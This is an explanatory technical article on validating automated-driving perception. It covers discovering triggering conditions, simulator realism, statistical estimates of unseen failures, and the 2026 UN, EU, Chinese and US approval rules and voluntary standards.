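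To turn failures into readable conditions, the team grouped the descriptions that the language model had written. The two worst scenarios both had "a dense cluster of obstacles near the agent's starting point", and the robot hit obstacles 89 times in 50 runs of one and 144 times in 50 runs of the other. The cluster is a reasonable candidate for a rule, but one scenario appears to be a revision of the other, so they are hardly independent evidence. Engineers could test the rule by moving the same obstacles away from the starting point and counting the collisions again.

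A violated constraint in simulation does not show which feature of the scenario caused it, or that the scenario could occur in reality. It may not even show unsafe behaviour. The team counts running out of time as a safety risk because it assumes that a stuck robot may start to move back and forth and hit something. It also lists gaps narrower than the robot as a triggering condition, although no robot of that size could pass through them. A reference driver, as in ISO 34502, would help distinguish impossible tasks from system weaknesses.

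### Testing obvious conditions

Automated searches can draw attention away from well-known conditions. The crashes that led to the Tesla investigation happened in glare, fog and dust, which any engineer would have known to test. Hüger argues that such conditions are easily neglected because easy and frequent images dominate a limited test budget, and good average results encourage too much trust in the system. His protocol, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC), therefore ranks images by risky conditions chosen in advance.

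Engineers assign each condition a weight:

weight ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Severity is how bad the consequences of a miss could be, and exposure is how plausible the condition is in the ODD. Overreliance is the risk that people trust the system too much, and detectability is how easily the system can cope with the condition. An image's score is the sum of the weights of its conditions. In Hüger's pedestrian experiment, partial concealment by a vehicle had a weight of 0.23, night 0.19, small or distant pedestrians 0.15, glare 0.11, crowds 0.08 and motion blur 0.05.

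These weights help to explain why the ranking selected none of the three glare images. It selected 200 of the 1,000 candidates, and 249 contained small pedestrians, which gave each a score of at least 0.15. An image with only glare scored 0.11, so it could not be selected. Hüger had given glare a low weight partly because it was rare in this collection, so the shortage of glare images led to even less testing of glare. Reserving a fixed number of tests for each condition would prevent this, and Hüger proposes doing so in future work.

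The experiment is weak evidence that the ranking finds especially difficult pedestrians. The detector missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the randomly selected images and 87.3% in the ranked ones, so the ranked pedestrians were slightly easier for it. The ranking also depended on the detector's own output for three of the six conditions, so if the detector misses a distant pedestrian completely, nothing marks the image as containing one.

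Hüger's main argument does not depend on these numbers. A discovered rule may identify a strange weakness that occurs once a year, while darkness occurs every night. A test plan should therefore reserve part of its budget for a fixed list of obvious conditions and part for discovered rules. If there are too few night images to test, the report should state this, because a good average could hide the gap.

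### Rules that describe the simulator

A rule found in a simulator may reflect a flaw in the simulator rather than a failure that would occur on the road. For example, if the software renders a wet road as a perfect mirror, the detector may miss pedestrians because of their sharp reflections. Real wet asphalt scatters more light, so the failure might never occur there. Lambertenghi and colleagues call such results false alarms. They call the opposite error false confidence, where the simulator is easier than reality and a real failure goes undetected. If the simulated sun causes no glare inside the lens, for example, the low-sun rule might never appear.

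To validate a sensor model, engineers record a real scene, recreate it in the simulator and compare the two sets of sensor data. For lidar, they can compare the strength of the reflections, the number of missing points and the loss of range in rain. For a camera, they can compare brightness, contrast and blur. They then run the detector on the real and simulated data and check whether it makes similar errors on both.

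*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends checking both how realistic the simulated rain is and whether it affects perception as real rain does, because a stated rainfall intensity alone does not make a test usable. Two simulators set to 20 mm of rain per hour could produce very different miss rates for the same perception system.

A network may produce similar outputs for real and synthetic images while relying on different evidence in each. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared real road images with synthetic versions of the same scenes. For each image, they calculated a small change that would shift a network's output by a set amount, and recorded which pixels had to change. If those pixels lie on the road in the real image but in the sky in the synthetic one, the network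 is probably relying on different evidence.

They tested ten image generators on 96 scenes with three networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. Of the 2,880 comparisons, 426 (15%) had relatively similar images and outputs but relatively large differences in the decisive pixels. The team ranked the comparisons against one another, so the 15% is not an error rate. On 60 further scenes, the agreement between outputs was almost uncorrelated with the agreement between decisive pixels. Results for individual generators are uncertain because two methods of finding the decisive pixels disagreed for two of the networks.

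The finding matters most for rules that name a cause. If a detector relies on the pedestrian's shadow in simulation but on the legs in real driving, a rule about shadows would be correct in simulation and useless outside it. Checking miss rates under normal conditions would not reveal the problem.

Evidence that covers the whole chain from sensor data to a test result is rare. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only three of those studies used measures from all four groups. They also note that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, permits idealised perception in its virtual tests. A simulator that qualifies for those tests may be suitable for checking braking and steering, but it cannot support a rule about missed pedestrians unless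 engineers validate its images as well.

### Confirming a rule on a track

A few physical tests can confirm or refute a rule if the predicted effect is large. In the worked example, the car failed to stop in 29% of the simulated runs that met the rule's conditions. Engineers could pick ten of those concrete scenarios at random and repeat them on a wet track with a dummy. If the true failure rate were 29%, the car would stop in all ten runs about 3% of the time, so that result would count strongly against the simulation. If the true rate were 2.5%, as on a wet road with high sun, three or more failures would occur less than 1% of the time.

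These calculations assume independent runs. Ten runs with the same dummy on one evening share clouds, water and clothing, so engineers should spread the runs over several evenings and vary the dummy. They should also write down the predicted results beforehand.

If the car passes on the track, the rule may still be right, because the water may have been too shallow or the sun too hazy. Engineers can check by comparing the pedestrian's contrast in the track recordings and the simulated images. If the contrast is the same but the detector misses only the simulated pedestrian, the rendering probably caused the miss. If the contrast was higher on the track, the test did not reproduce the condition.

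Track tests should also include scenarios that the car passed in simulation. Suppose engineers repeat 20 simulated failures and 20 simulated passes on the track, and the car fails 13 of the first group and one of the second. The seven failures that did not recur suggest false alarms, which waste engineering time. The one unexpected failure suggests false confidence and deserves more attention, because simulation alone would have missed it. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing all four counts from such paired tests and reporting tests close to the pass limit separately, since small differences can easily change their result.

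Simulated tests usually far outnumber physical ones. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), for example, covers more than 10,000 simulated scenarios but only a limited set of tests with a real vehicle. The real tests confirmed that perception got worse as the simulation had suggested, but they also supplied data for calibrating the simulation, so the agreement is not fully independent. Engineers should keep some physical tests out of the calibration and use them only to check the simulation.

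Recordings from ordinary driving are a cheaper intermediate step. Engineers can use them to check whether the detector misses real pedestrians in low sun on wet roads, but not how the car would have behaved, because braking earlier would have changed every later image. Physical results also become somewhat less useful when developers retrain the detector or update the simulator. Engineers can then rerun all five groups of simulated tests and repeat a few of the track tests whose results are most likely to have changed.

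## How many triggering conditions remain undiscovered

Tests in a simulator or on a track can confirm a known rule, but they reveal little about undiscovered conditions. Those conditions lead to the unknown hazardous scenarios in area 3 of ISO 21448, and engineers cannot tell how many remain from the number of rules already found.

Waymo's driverless taxis met such conditions on public roads in the United States in 2026. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) reports a June recall of cars that could enter construction zones at speed. Several had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles on 30 November because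 some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. The failures may lie in planning rather than perception, but roadworks and police officers directing traffic are both common. Because the November recall again involved closed lanes, the June remedy may not have covered every kind of closure.

### Where conditions get lost

A discovery method is limited by what its data contain, what its simulator can vary, what its image generator can depict and what its language model can describe. For example, the lidar recordings of Adee and colleagues came almost entirely from motorways. If their detector had trouble with trams, the recordings would contain few if any examples, and no analysis of them would produce a rule about trams.

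A simulator can include trams, but it varies only what its programmers made adjustable. Suppose road salt dries on a camera lens and scatters the light of oncoming headlights. A simulator that models only clean lenses could run thousands of night drives without producing any failure this scattering causes.

Image generators are trained on photographs, which also have gaps. Many LED lamps flicker too fast for the eye to see, and a camera with a very short exposure can capture them while they are dark. A generator prompted for a car braking at night will probably draw its brake lights lit, because they are lit in most photographs of braking cars. It would then never produce a pair of images that reveals the flicker.

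A language model has to put a triggering condition into words. For example, a detector might miss people whose jackets have a fine weave that interferes with the camera's pixel grid, and a model describing those images would probably write "grey jacket". The detector would still find most people in grey jackets, so the rule would have low precision and engineers might drop it.

Combining methods helps because ordinary recordings show the effects of dirty lenses and flickering lamps even if no label mentions them. But methods that use similar language models may still miss the same conditions.

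Benchmarks rarely measure this loss. Zhang and colleagues reported that GH-ESD found 90% of the failures that researchers had defined beforehand, but it could find a much smaller share of all failures.

### The long tail

Tech Brew (2026) reports that Ed Olson, who heads the automated-driving company May Mobility, gives a disco-style ball as an example of a surprise on the road. Engineers could add one to a simulator in a day, but the next surprise would be something else. Whether adding surprises one at a time ever makes the car much safer depends on how many kinds there are and how often each occurs.

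Koopman (2018) compared two hypothetical worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and its developers test it for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
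| Kinds seen during the test | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after all fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

The developers do the same work in both worlds, but in the second it barely changes the risk. Statisticians call the second world's distribution heavy-tailed because very rare events together make up a large share of the total. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to the grand prize in a lottery, which matters most but is unlikely to appear in a sample of tickets. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering conditions are distributed this way, finding enough of them may be economically infeasible.

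It is uncertain which world real roads resemble more. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and the numbers are illustrative. But developers can look for signs of a heavy tail in their own systems' failures.

### Estimating the unseen share

The usual tool is the Good-Turing estimate, published in 1953. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, according to I. J. Good, whom *STADS* (2018) cites. For triggering conditions, the formula is:

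Estimated share of failures due to unseen conditions = number of conditions seen exactly once / number of all failures observed

Suppose a test fleet records 2,000 failures, engineers trace each one to a condition, and 30 conditions appear only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will come from a condition not yet seen is then 30/2,000, or 1.5%.

This works because each of the 2,000 failures can be checked against the rest as if it had come last. For 30 of them, the condition does not appear among the other 1,999, so each of those 30 would have been a surprise. The estimate is close to zero in Koopman's first world, where hardly any kind of surprise appears just once, and 99% in his second, where about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind.

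The formula estimates the share of failures that come from unseen conditions, not the number of those conditions, so the 1.5% could represent one condition or a thousand. The share must also be multiplied by the failure rate to show how often such failures occur. If the 2,000 failures occurred over 10 million kilometres, there were 200 per million kilometres, and about three of those would come from unseen conditions. The formula does not account for severity, so a harmless late detection counts the same as a failure to detect a child.

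The number of conditions seen only once could by chance have been anywhere from about 20 to 43 instead of 30, which would put the estimate between 1.0% and 2.1%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives an error bound that holds for any distribution. With 2,000 independent failures, the typical error is at most about 1.8 percentage points, which is small compared with an estimate of 40% but larger than an estimate of 1.5%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator is accurate relative to the true share for every possible distribution. The difficulty is greatest when the share is very small, which is what developers hope to demonstrate.

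The estimate also depends on what counts as one condition. If engineers record every failure in poor light as "bad visibility", few conditions will appear only once. If they divide low sun by road surface, coat colour and street width, many combinations will appear only once and the estimate will rise, even though the car and the roads are the same. Engineers should decide how finely to divide conditions before counting, ideally separating them where they would apply different remedies.

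Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, demonstrate this with motion data from wearable sensors. Their 14 activities became 78 states once they also distinguished the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples, and they found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions. Any small data set will give such a high figure if it is divided finely enough. Pal and colleagues also calculated the 95% from observed frequencies, which give a state with no examples a probability of zero, so it measures how much of the data is rare, not how much is still unseen.

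### Why the failures must come from ordinary driving

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that past and future failures are independent draws from the same distribution. Failures from a targeted search do not meet this assumption. Suppose a simulator search tries small variations of the 30 conditions seen once, because further failures are easiest to find there. Once it finds another failure for each of them, no condition appears only once and the estimate falls to zero, even though the search has tested only variations of known conditions. A search that rewards novelty could instead raise the estimate by adding many conditions that appear once in the simulator but that no car will ever encounter.

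Software testers have measured this error. In fuzzing, they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and many tools mostly vary inputs that have already reached new parts of the program. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for undirected testing substantially underestimate the remaining risk in such a guided search. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed to test orders of magnitude longer. Böhme and colleagues developed estimators that account for the guidance, but any such estimate covers only errors the search could have reached, so an estimate from the simulator with clean lenses would not include the dried salt.

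Applying the formula to the counts from Adee and colleagues would be a misuse, because the team selected the scenes for being surprising. For the scenes flagged because of missed objects, their experts suggested nine possible conditions a total of 82 times, not counting labelling errors. Only one of these, a divider on the road, came up exactly once, so the formula would give 1/82, or 1.2%. The experts also found no explanation for another 29 scenes. If each of those had its own unnamed condition, the estimate would be 30/111, or 27%. Adee and colleagues do not make this calculation.

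Engineers still need targeted searches, because sampling ordinary driving can take too long to expose a rare fault. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare the two approaches mathematically and conclude that neither is always better. Suppose there are ten logical scenarios and a budget of 1,000 tests, and a fault makes the car fail in 1% of the concrete versions of one scenario. If engineers run 100 tests on each scenario, they have a 63% chance of finding the fault. If they instead sample from ordinary driving, their chance is only 10% when the faulty scenario makes up 1% of driving, but over 99% when that scenario makes up half.

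Zhao and colleagues also warn that finding more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once every 5,000 years of operation. A search that finds only such faults reduces the risk less than one that finds a few "5-year bugs". Even the rare faults matter for a large fleet, though, because a fleet the size of Waymo's, in continuous service, would have a failure from each 5,000-year bug about once a year.

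### Rules that look real by chance

A search that tries many candidate rules will also report triggering conditions that do not exist. Suppose a language model proposes 200 false rules and 20 true ones, and software tests each at the 5% level, so each false rule has a 5% chance of passing. About ten false rules will pass. If the test also recognises 16 of the true rules, the engineers receive about 26 findings, of which about ten are wrong.

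Multiple testing can be hard to notice when it happens inside a method. GH-ESD, for example, evaluates a hypothesis by the steepest of many error trends, some calculated from as few as five objects. The more groups it examines, the more likely one is to have a steep trend by chance. Its stricter version also examines several group sizes for every hypothesis.

A related mistake occurs when engineers choose and score a rule on the same images. Suppose 200 rules each match 50 images, and the detector's true error rate is 10% for every rule. A rule will match five errors on average, but the one with the most will usually match at least 11, an apparent error rate of 22% or more. On new images, its error rate will fall back to about 10%. The apparent error rate is also inflated for a rule that describes a real weakness, because the engineers probably noticed it in a sample that exaggerated its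 effect.

Held-out data solve the second problem. Engineers set aside some drives before the search begins and score the finished rules on them once. If they adjust a rule and score it again on the same drives, those drives are no longer held out. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by generating 500 new scenes for each finished failure rule.

The first problem requires a correction for the number of tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of candidates. With 200 candidates, a rule must pass at the 0.025% level, and the chance of one or more false findings is at most 5%. However, many true rules with weak effects will also fail, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to find dangers. A reasonable compromise is to search at the 5% level, accept that some of the 26 rules that pass are false, and test all 26 on held-out drives at 5%/26, or about 0.2%.

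Engineers should also write down each rule, its thresholds and the result that would refute it before they open the held-out data. Otherwise, someone who sees where the errors lie can easily change "sun below 15 degrees" to "sun below 12 degrees".

### What zero failures prove

If n independent tests produce no failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 1%.

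ISO 21448 applies the same reasoning to driving distance in an annex. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, give the formula as:

Required distance without an event = −ln(α) / accepted rate

Here α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is not safe enough. For α = 5% and one event per million kilometres, the required distance is about 3 million kilometres. If an event occurs, the test has failed. The developers cannot simply extend it, because repeated extensions would give an unsafe system more chances to pass. A test that allows one event from the outset requires about 4.7 million kilometres.

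The formula assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant average rate, and that the route covers the relevant scenarios. A car could accumulate 3 million kilometres by driving the same 100-kilometre road 30,000 times, but the result would apply only to that road.

Frames from one drive are not independent either, since they share the same street, weather and often the same pedestrian. Suppose engineers have 3,000 images from ten drives and the detector makes no mistakes. If each image counts as a test, the upper bound on the share of images with a mistake is 0.1%. If each drive counts as a single test, the upper bound on the share of drives with a mistake is about 26%. The right bound may lie between the two, but engineers would have to measure how strongly the frames depend on one another before claiming anything better than 26%.

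The Good-Turing estimate has the same weakness. If the 2,000 failures were images from only 200 encounters, a condition encountered once might appear in ten images and so not be counted as seen once. Counting by image could then give an estimate near zero, while counting by encounter would give 15% if 30 conditions each appeared in only one of the 200 encounters.

### A lidar test across conditions

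*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (October 2026) tests whether a performance target carries over from one condition to another, and measures how much this choice of unit affects the test. The lidar detector combines four networks and rejects a detection if their estimates of a car's position differ too much or their confidence that a car is there is too low. The target limits the share of wrong detections among those accepted, averaged over frames, to 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. The team also tried limits of 5% and 10% to explore what the test could detect.

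The team selected an uncertainty threshold on data from one condition, such as clear weather, and applied it unchanged to data from another, such as rain. It then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in the new condition. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Met:** the whole interval is at or below the limit.
- **Not met:** the whole interval is above the limit.
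- **Not determined:** the interval extends from below the limit to above it.

The data consisted of 3,769 frames from KITTI and 6,019 from nuScenes, both public collections. The team compared near objects with far ones, clear weather with rain, and KITTI with nuScenes. It fixed the limits in advance and recorded dated predictions. It evaluated each of the 240 results twice, once treating each frame as an independent unit and once treating each continuous recording as one.

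| | Frames | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to test a 1% limit, if none has a wrong detection | 368 | 368 |
| Available for testing: KITTI, near objects | 1,500 | About 21 |
| Available for testing: nuScenes, near objects | 2,209 | About 67 |
| Available for testing: nuScenes, rain | 414 | 9 to 12 |
| Results that were met or not met, out of 240 | 168 | 5 |

The frame counts suggest that targets met under one set of conditions are often missed under another. At the 10% limit, thresholds set on near objects failed for far ones, and thresholds set in clear weather failed in rain. Each failure occurred for at least one of the two uncertainty measures, in at least four of five random divisions of the data. At the 1% limit, only the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions. Even if the frames are independent, up to six of the 240 results could be wrong by chance.

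Almost all of this evidence disappears when it is counted in recordings. The five remaining results were all "met", at the 10% limit. The team added this stricter analysis after setting its original plan, but selective reporting is an unlikely explanation because the analysis weakened the team's own findings. The study therefore does not establish that rain or distance makes the detector miss its target, and these collections are too small to settle the question at 1%.

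A threshold can also meet the target while rejecting most correct detections. At the 1% limit, thresholds that met the target after a transfer accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. Even a detector that rejected everything would meet it, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. The team therefore recommends a second target for missed objects. The increase in wrong detections in rain also did not show up in a common measure of how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections. The measure rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, while the share of wrong detections grew from 33% to 42%.

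So far, this section has covered only conditions that someone had already identified. If 150 recordings are too few to determine whether rain matters at the 1% limit, they are also too few to rule out hundreds of rarer conditions that nobody has thought to test.

### The residual risk of unknown scenarios

Engineers need far less driving to estimate the risk from a condition once they know what it is. An annex of ISO 21448 splits the rate of hazardous behaviour into how often the condition occurs and how often the car fails under that condition. Suppose developers allow ten hazardous events per billion kilometres for pedestrians in low sun on a wet road. Demonstrating this directly would take 300 million kilometres without an event. If recordings show that such encounters occur at most twice per million kilometres, the car meets the target as long as it fails in no more than 0.5% of them.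 About 740 independent staged encounters without a failure would demonstrate that. With 97.5% confidence in both the encounter rate and the failure rate, the combined confidence is at least 95%.

The staged encounters have to resemble real ones. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, near-misses occur in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) but only 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Running more simulations would make the simulated rate more precise but would not correct any bias in the simulator.

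Engineers cannot use this shortcut for an unknown condition, because they can neither measure how often it occurs nor stage it. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce field testing, including simulation, scenario-based tests and routes chosen for their difficulty. They found substantial shortcomings in every approach, though they acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, and concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads. A fleet of 4,488 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would take about eleven months to cover 300 million kilometres. Every software update during that time could introduce new failures, so the developers would have to justify counting the kilometres driven before it.

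## What approval authorities and assessors ask for

No developer can drive far enough before release to rule out every unknown condition, so approval authorities have to rely partly on evidence other than test driving. The rules on what evidence they should accept changed considerably in 2026.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. The rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task themselves, not driver assistance such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The forum voted twice on the same requirements because its members belong to two overlapping agreements (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose 62 parties recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical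 Regulation No. 26, which the United States, China and Canada voted for, falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition.

Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13 of the 62) object. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to do so. So many objections seem unlikely, because the vote in June was unanimous.

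Manufacturers will need a safety management system, meaning documented processes for finding and handling risks throughout a product's life, and auditors will check it. They must also test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles after release. These requirements are summarized in *ADS* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a co-chair of the drafting group as saying in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. Under Regulation 185, a national approval authority assesses all this. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers should explain how they apply that comparison.

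The forum may adopt a guidance document in March 2027, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports. It will add no obligations, but the proposals for its text, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, indicate how assessors may work:

- **Coverage of tests:** Manufacturers can show it by operating environment, required behaviours, type of scenario and traffic rules. The European Commission, which proposed this list, added that no single item is enough.
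- **Confirmatory tests:** Assessors can choose their own scenarios, partly from the claims in the safety case. If a manufacturer claims that its car stops for pedestrians in low sun, they can test exactly that.
- **Collisions during testing:** The manufacturer must analyse the root cause. If the system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the causes.

None of these summaries mentions triggering conditions in the ISO sense or explanations of how a model reaches its outputs, though regulators have begun to discuss explanations. In October 2026, Japan raised concerns about end-to-end driving models because engineers can see little of how such a model reaches its outputs and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan wants regulators to list the problems before considering specific requirements. The Netherlands proposed an "AI management system"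 that would regulate data, model development and updates through a company's processes and avoid AI tests for individual products. Both proposals appear on GlobalAutoRegs. A new working group first meets on 7 December and has until January 2029 to draft amendments. Japan's approach could eventually lead regulators to demand explanations of a model, while under the Dutch approach discovered rules would probably stay in the company's records.

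### The European Union

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles that serve a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. A national type-approval authority assesses each application, often through a testing organisation called a technical service.

The regulation defines "operational safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies such as missed detections, from disturbances such as fog, shadows and sunlight, and from foreseeable misuse. This is nearly the same as SOTIF. The regulation's definition of critical scenarios includes "low sunlight glaring cameras", which is close to the low-sun example. The definitions do not use the term "triggering condition", but assessors should know it because they must be competent in ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 forerunner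 of ISO 21448.

The manufacturer prepares three sets of documents:

- **The application** briefly describes the system, the choice of test scenarios, the results and their uncertainty.
- **The formal documentation package** covers the ODD, the system's functions and structure, and the safety concept. The authority must keep it available for at least ten years after production ends.
- **The confidential analysis** shows how the system will avoid or mitigate hazards. It stays with the manufacturer, but the authority can inspect it, for example at the company's engineering offices.

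The formal package must list every sensed input and describe how it affects the system's behaviour. This is easy for a wheel-speed sensor, but a camera image contains millions of values, and nobody can fully describe their joint effect on a neural network. Manufacturers will presumably describe the camera as a whole. A behaviour rule could make that description more informative, but the provision does not require such a rule.

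Assessors spot-check whether the safety argument is logical and the test plans cover enough scenarios. The authority then tests selected functions on a track and observes the vehicle in real traffic. It must also check some scenarios that are critical for detection, such as one with a hard-to-detect object. Simulation may supplement the required physical tests but not replace them. The manufacturer must still demonstrate that the vehicle remains under safe control in untested conditions inside the ODD. The European Commission (2025) has since published guidance on the authority's tests and the ODD.

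Under the acceptance criterion, a system must not increase risk compared with human-driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, so manufacturers have a reason to look for specific conditions in which it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers hit 50 pedestrians crossing by day per billion kilometres, 4 of them in low sun on wet roads, and that an automated system hits 30, 12 of them in those conditions. The system passes if the manufacturer treats all daytime crossings as one scenario, but fails if low sun on a wet road is a separate scenario, because there it hits three times as many pedestrians as human drivers do. Manufacturers can use discovered rules to find where a scenario needs dividing.

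The regulation also states that the parameters of critical scenarios should not be limited to values already in databases. This favours searching in a simulator over relying on recordings alone.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking. Manufacturers could previously register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year. The amendment is a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. In one test, the smallest road user that the system can detect is placed on ramps, behind curves and in a parking space. The list of positions does not specify lighting, but the approval authority may add conditions and sets the pass criteria. If a manufacturer had found that its detector misses small children at the foot of dim ramps, the authority would have good reason to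 add that case.

### China and the United States

In August 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which controls market access, announced a mandatory standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a driver must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where the system needs no driver within its ODD, but excludes automated parking. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must improve their safety assurance throughout a product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests. The ministry plans to improve its testing methods.

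The newspaper does not mention SOTIF, explanations of models, or which documents an assessor will see. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. The documents may therefore resemble those for the UN rules, but a UN safety case may not be enough in China.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves an automated driving system before sale. The country's vote in Geneva does not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the rules. A party that decides it cannot adopt them must explain why in writing. The notice lists a valid safety case among the draft's requirements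 and invites comments on technical merit, conflicts with US standards and effects on innovation.

NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the revised guidance may include chapters on safety cases, validation and roadworks. But crash reporting is mandatory, and NHTSA has asked to renew the reporting scheme for another three years. A US manufacturer is therefore most likely to have to explain a triggering condition after something has gone wrong, as in the Tesla investigation.

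### Voluntary standards for learned components

The EU regulation requires assessors to know the standards for functional safety and SOTIF, but neither covers training data in detail. Assessors are likely to use three newer documents for learned perception, none of which is mandatory under the rules described above.

ISO/PAS 8800, first published in December 2024, is the most specific of the standards. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. Developers set requirements for a data set, analyse how gaps or errors in it could affect safety, verify it and maintain it after release, much as they would with an engineered part. For example, a requirement might set the minimum share of training images that show pedestrians in low sun. The standard covers both faults and "output insufficiencies", where the component's output is not good enough although nothing has malfunctioned.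 Developers present their evidence as an assurance argument, which can become part of the vehicle's safety case. A failure rule fits naturally into the safety analysis and can also lead to a new data requirement.

UL 4600, whose third edition dates from March 2023, is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. It lists the topics a safety case must address but does not prescribe a design or a numerical level of acceptable risk. For machine learning, these topics include how developers collected their data, whether training and test data are separate, and how the system handles unfamiliar inputs. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds on the road. If a safety case claims that the detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians in low sun, the miss rate on fleet recordings could be an indicator. UL 4600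 also requires an independent assessment of the safety case.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the whole automated driving system. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* describes it as guidance for achieving and demonstrating the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems through design, testing and activities after release. ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems that were in operation or under development when it was published. An assessor would probably turn to ISO/PAS 8800 for questions about training data. ISO/TS 5083 is more useful for checking whether a weakness in perception has led to a change elsewhere in the system, such as a lower speed in glare.

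### Testing behaviour instead of mechanisms

In the EU, an authority can approve a vehicle without anyone knowing which features its perception network relies on. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) identifies three changes from traditional vehicle approval in how the EU regulation deals with such opaque systems. The operational design domain (ODD) limits where the system may drive. Scenario tests evaluate how the whole system behaves, not the mechanisms of its components. Regulators also rely more on road tests and on surveillance after sale, so testing continues after deployment.

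Under the EU regulation, the authority tests individual units by simulating an internal failure and checking how the vehicle reacts. A network that misses pedestrians in low sun has no such failure, so the assessor can discover its weakness only through the vehicle's behaviour or in the manufacturer's analysis.

Eriksson's main criticism is that approval never resolves the uncertainty about these systems. In Eriksson's view, regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after deployment, while other road users become subjects in an experiment. The regulation partly supports this criticism. Approval means that the authority considers the remaining risk acceptable, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life. The manufacturer must report relevant incidents and close safety gaps that appear after registration, and the certificate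 for its safety management system lasts at most three years.

The European Commission argues that automated driving is too complex for performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers must also provide documentation and data from vehicles in use. The UN working group must keep its rules performance-based and technology-neutral. A pedestrian test fits that requirement because it works for both modular systems and end-to-end models. A test of the detector's internal mechanism would have to change with the design. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the global rules, told AFP that they are "not a compromise on safety".

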